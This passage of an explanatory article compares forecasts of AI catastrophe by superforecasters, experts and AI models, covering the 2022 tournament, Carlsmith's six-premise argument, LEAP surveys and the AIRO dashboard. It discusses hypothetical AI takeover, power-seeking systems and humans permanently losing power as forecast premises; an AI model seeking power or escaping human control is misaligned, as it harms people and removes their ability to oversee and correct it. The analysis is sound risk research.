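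The definition of existential catastrophe leaves out some outcomes that many people fear. If an AI seized power permanently but kept several million people alive in a functioning economy, that would not count as an existential catastrophe. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading. During the project, one concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe because they had come to think that a takeover without such a catastrophe was more likely.

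The groups also differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, while three sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but expected human dominance to last another 350 years. They argued that the last few percent of tasks might stay out of reach for a long time, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that physical skills would develop more slowly than mental ones. They also thought people might choose not to use such AI widely, giving this a 20% chance by 2100 compared with the concerned group's 4%.

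### Slow change or displacement

The two groups' forecasts rested on different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics generally assumed that big changes take a long time, because new technologies need years of testing and investment, people resist them, and governments respond when something goes wrong. The concerned group reasoned from the history of species. When humans spread across the world, large mammals died out on most continents, usually without anyone intending it. On this view, people should expect to lose out to anything much more capable unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise.

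Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics applied the rule to the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that humans would stay safe alongside machines smarter than themselves. Each side also thought the other's scenario required many unlikely steps. The sceptics listed everything that had to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group listed everything that had to go right for it to survive.

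Evidence does not easily settle this kind of disagreement, because people interpret it through the views they already hold. The institute asked participants how a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070 would change their estimate of the risk. Of the 22 participants, ten said it would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI well enough to profit from it. Both groups in the debate included people who held each view.

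Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why some people trust theoretical arguments with many steps while others trust past rates of change. They suggest training, personality and social pressure as possible reasons. Either habit can mislead, since theorists have often predicted upheavals that never happened and people who relied on precedent have failed to foresee real changes.

### Where superforecasters leave the argument

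In a separate project, Good Judgment had a group of superforecasters review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which breaks the case for AI risk into six premises about the period up to 2070. They estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. They worked alone at first, then discussed their forecasts as a team and made final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith compares the results with his own estimates.

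| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that can plan and act strategically in the world | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all humans permanently lose power to them | 40% | 5% |
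| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more likely than Carlsmith did, and the second half much less likely. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. For the last three, the products are 0.5% for them and 25% for him. Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on the final premise, which he considers largely a question of ethics. Without it, his figures still give a 5.4% chance that humans permanently lose power, about ten times the superforecasters' 0.5% for the same outcome.

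The factual disagreement is therefore mostly about whether dangerous AI would do enormous damage and whether people would stop it. A good record of forecasting wars and elections might help answer these questions, but it may be a poor guide to a conflict with something much smarter than people.

It is unclear whether going through Carlsmith's argument raised the superforecasters' estimates, because Good Judgment did not publish what the same people thought beforehand. Their 1% by 2070 is higher than the 2022 tournament's 0.38% for extinction by 2100, despite covering a shorter period, but Carlsmith's outcome is broader than extinction. The format may also have affected the answers, since multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the six premises gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. The product of medians from different people need not match their overall estimate, but forecasters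 may also underestimate a risk when they split it into many steps, for example by forgetting to assume that the earlier steps have already happened.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the forecasts. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters' numbers on long-run questions without arguments he found convincing. He acknowledged that their advantage might lie in how they weigh considerations everyone already knows, which is hard to show in a written argument. He also accepted that their lower numbers had to make him less worried if higher ones would have made him more worried, though he thought he would have expected their numbers to be lower than his.

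## How the forecasts have fared since 2022

### The 38 questions with answers

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's shorter-run questions had answers by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them that September. Some of the biggest surprises were on the AI questions. Participants forecast how well AI models would do on three standard tests, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). They also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

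| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on the speed of AI should, by Bayes' rule, multiply their odds in favor of the experts after each result by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it. That ratio is between 2 and 4 in every row. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which is too high because all four results came from the same general rise in AI ability, and a forecaster who underestimated that rise would probably miss all of them.

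The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

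Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters were still less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Neither rule helps forecast extinction, since there is no trend to extend and "no change" always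 predicts survival.

### What the misses mean for the risk estimates

One reason to think AI won't kill everyone by 2100 is that it might advance slowly, and that reason is now weaker. But the superforecasters' answers suggest that slow progress explains only part of their low estimates. Their 2022 median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1% when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070, still a third of the AI specialists' unconditional 3%. The sceptics of 2023 also expected very capable AI this century and kept their low estimates. Most of the gap between the groups came from beliefs about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, and an AI winning a maths medal doesn't test those beliefs.

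Superforecasters' expectation of gradual change may have made them misjudge AI's abilities, and it may also be making them misjudge its dangers. This is a fair reason to discount their estimate somewhat. But the same expectation helped them forecast hydrogen and carbon capture more accurately than the experts did, so the record doesn't show that it makes forecasts worse in general.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so neither the more worried participants nor the less worried ones can claim to have been better forecasters. But this is a weak test, because participants differed so little in accuracy that a real connection could be hard to detect with 38 questions. The accuracy score also combined AI with subjects like bioweapons and renewable energy, so we can't tell from it whether the people who foresaw AI's progress were more worried about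 it.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. In one, participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### The record since 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In August and September, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second round (*Wave 2*, 2025). The experts were computer scientists, people working in industry, economists and think-tank researchers.

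Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, noted that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The company heads have turned out to be closer on the speed of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

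Todd chose which forecasts to count, and he has a stake in the result because he is a member of the panel and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But his figures include his own mistakes, and the forecasts were far too low. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's predictions. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average in every group, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

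AI also nearly reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts while the survey was still open. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about the longest software tasks AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a task takes a human expert. The best model at the time could complete 1.5-hour tasks. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and the median expert 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs the test, reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

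Nearly everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In the second round of LEAP, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

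Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The panel's forecast was also lower than its members' doubts about AI alone would justify, because many who gave low forecasts were considering the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and payment. Other reasons for low forecasts look worse now. Several people wrote that the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that language models could not produce, and some thought AI would first need an entirely new design.

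Forecasts made under other conditions were no better. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. On this question, AI researchers made the same error as superforecasters despite their expertise.

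Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. They expected workers to use AI for about 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a small error compared with those on FrontierMath. So far, forecasters have been roughly right about AI's effects on the wider world, despite being badly wrong about its performance in tests. That gives some support to the sceptics' view that society absorbs new technology slowly. However, the evidence covers only 18 months, and slow adoption by businesses would be little reassurance if the danger came from a few very capable systems that were not widely used.

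### What people estimate now

Superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI's impact more than experts have. In mid-2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap roughly halved in nine months, whereas four months of argument in 2022 had barely changed either group's views on risk.

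Superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than experts do. In the 2026 survey, the term meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The median probability that it arrives by 2100 is 80% in both groups, so the typical expert gives it only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

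Strictly, these are forecasts of when most LEAP panellists will agree that such AI exists, which could be later than its actual arrival. This distinction has caused confusion before, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers pointed out an error about a question on what panellists would say, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Even though superforecasters now expect AI sooner, about 70% of them predict that it will be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

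In May and June 2026, LEAP's ninth round covered catastrophe, using the same threshold as in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians under slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and under rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In September, the institute published the medians assuming neither scenario in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

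| LEAP experts' median for a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high if they assume rapid progress. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate was about four and a half times as high if they assumed general AI by 2070, although that question was about extinction. Both groups think faster progress raises the risk considerably, but they still consider survival by far the more likely outcome.

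AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for catastrophe by 2100. The 5% from LEAP's experts isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried, because the two samples are so different. The 12% came from 30 volunteers who specialised in AI, in a tournament where many of the experts had ties to effective altruism. LEAP's experts are a much larger group that includes economists and policy researchers. The lower figure does suggest that the 2022 medians depended heavily on whom the institute had recruited. Both figures are for catastrophe, not extinction. If LEAP's experts think extinction is about a quarter as likely as catastrophe, as the 2022 specialists' medians implied, their 5% corresponds to a little over 1% for extinction.

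The institute's summary of the ninth round gives catastrophe medians for experts but not for superforecasters, so we can't tell from it whether the old gap has narrowed. Both groups also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put this at 70% and experts at 62%. So superforecasters aren't generally inclined to call AI safe, and any remaining disagreement must be about how far a disaster would grow. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protections before one could kill a tenth of humanity.

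The threshold for a disaster can change an estimate more than the choice of experts does. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) describes a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years under business as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or severe intangible harm to civilisation, so these estimates are not comparable with LEAP's 0.3% by 2030.

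### Forecasts by AI systems

The institute's highest recent estimate comes from AI models. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project Harford wrote about, which collects forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard shows the median of the four forecasts and updates weekly. At launch, the median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is more than twice the LEAP experts' 5%.

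The Forecasting Research Institute's main argument for taking these numbers seriously is that AI models now forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. Some ForecastBench questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and the others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead. By July 2026 the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, and one system, built by the company Cassi AI, had scored better than the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also warns that the superforecasters'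 forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so competes with these systems, objected to the claim in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. It also complains that many market questions are really data questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which is far from the unprecedented events that its clients ask about. Its other main worry is that the systems copy market prices. Forecasts by one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

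Superforecasters on LEAP had raised similar doubts months earlier. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median forecast for when AI would beat the benchmark was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. Many said such a win would mean little, partly because so many systems enter that one could eventually win by luck.

The worry about copying has some support. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that by August 2026 no ForecastBench entrant had reliably beaten the market price available to it, after allowing for the number of entrants. Those entrants include the superforecasters' median, so the result doesn't show that humans have an edge.

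The complaint that the human baseline is outdated is weaker than it was in July, because the forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and people forecasting at the same time. Professional forecasters clearly won several of these in 2024 and 2025. In the summer 2026 contest, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI entrant. On ordinary short-run questions, the best AI systems are now close to the best people.

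This does little to show whether the 12.3% is accurate. The systems that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench were mostly specialised forecasting tools, while AIRO uses general-purpose models, which Alexander estimates are about six months behind. More importantly, the ForecastBench questions resolve soon, and many have plentiful data or a market price to start from, whereas a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 has neither. The same difficulty limits the superforecasters' record. Alexander adds that AI forecasters, like human ones, have kept underestimating AI progress.

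The four models' estimates aren't independent either. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all of them can find published human estimates of AI risk when they search the web. If they rely on those estimates, as GPT-4.5 seems to have relied on market prices, the dashboard partly repeats existing human forecasts. Even so, their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, made in the same week in response to the same question, differ fivefold, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).
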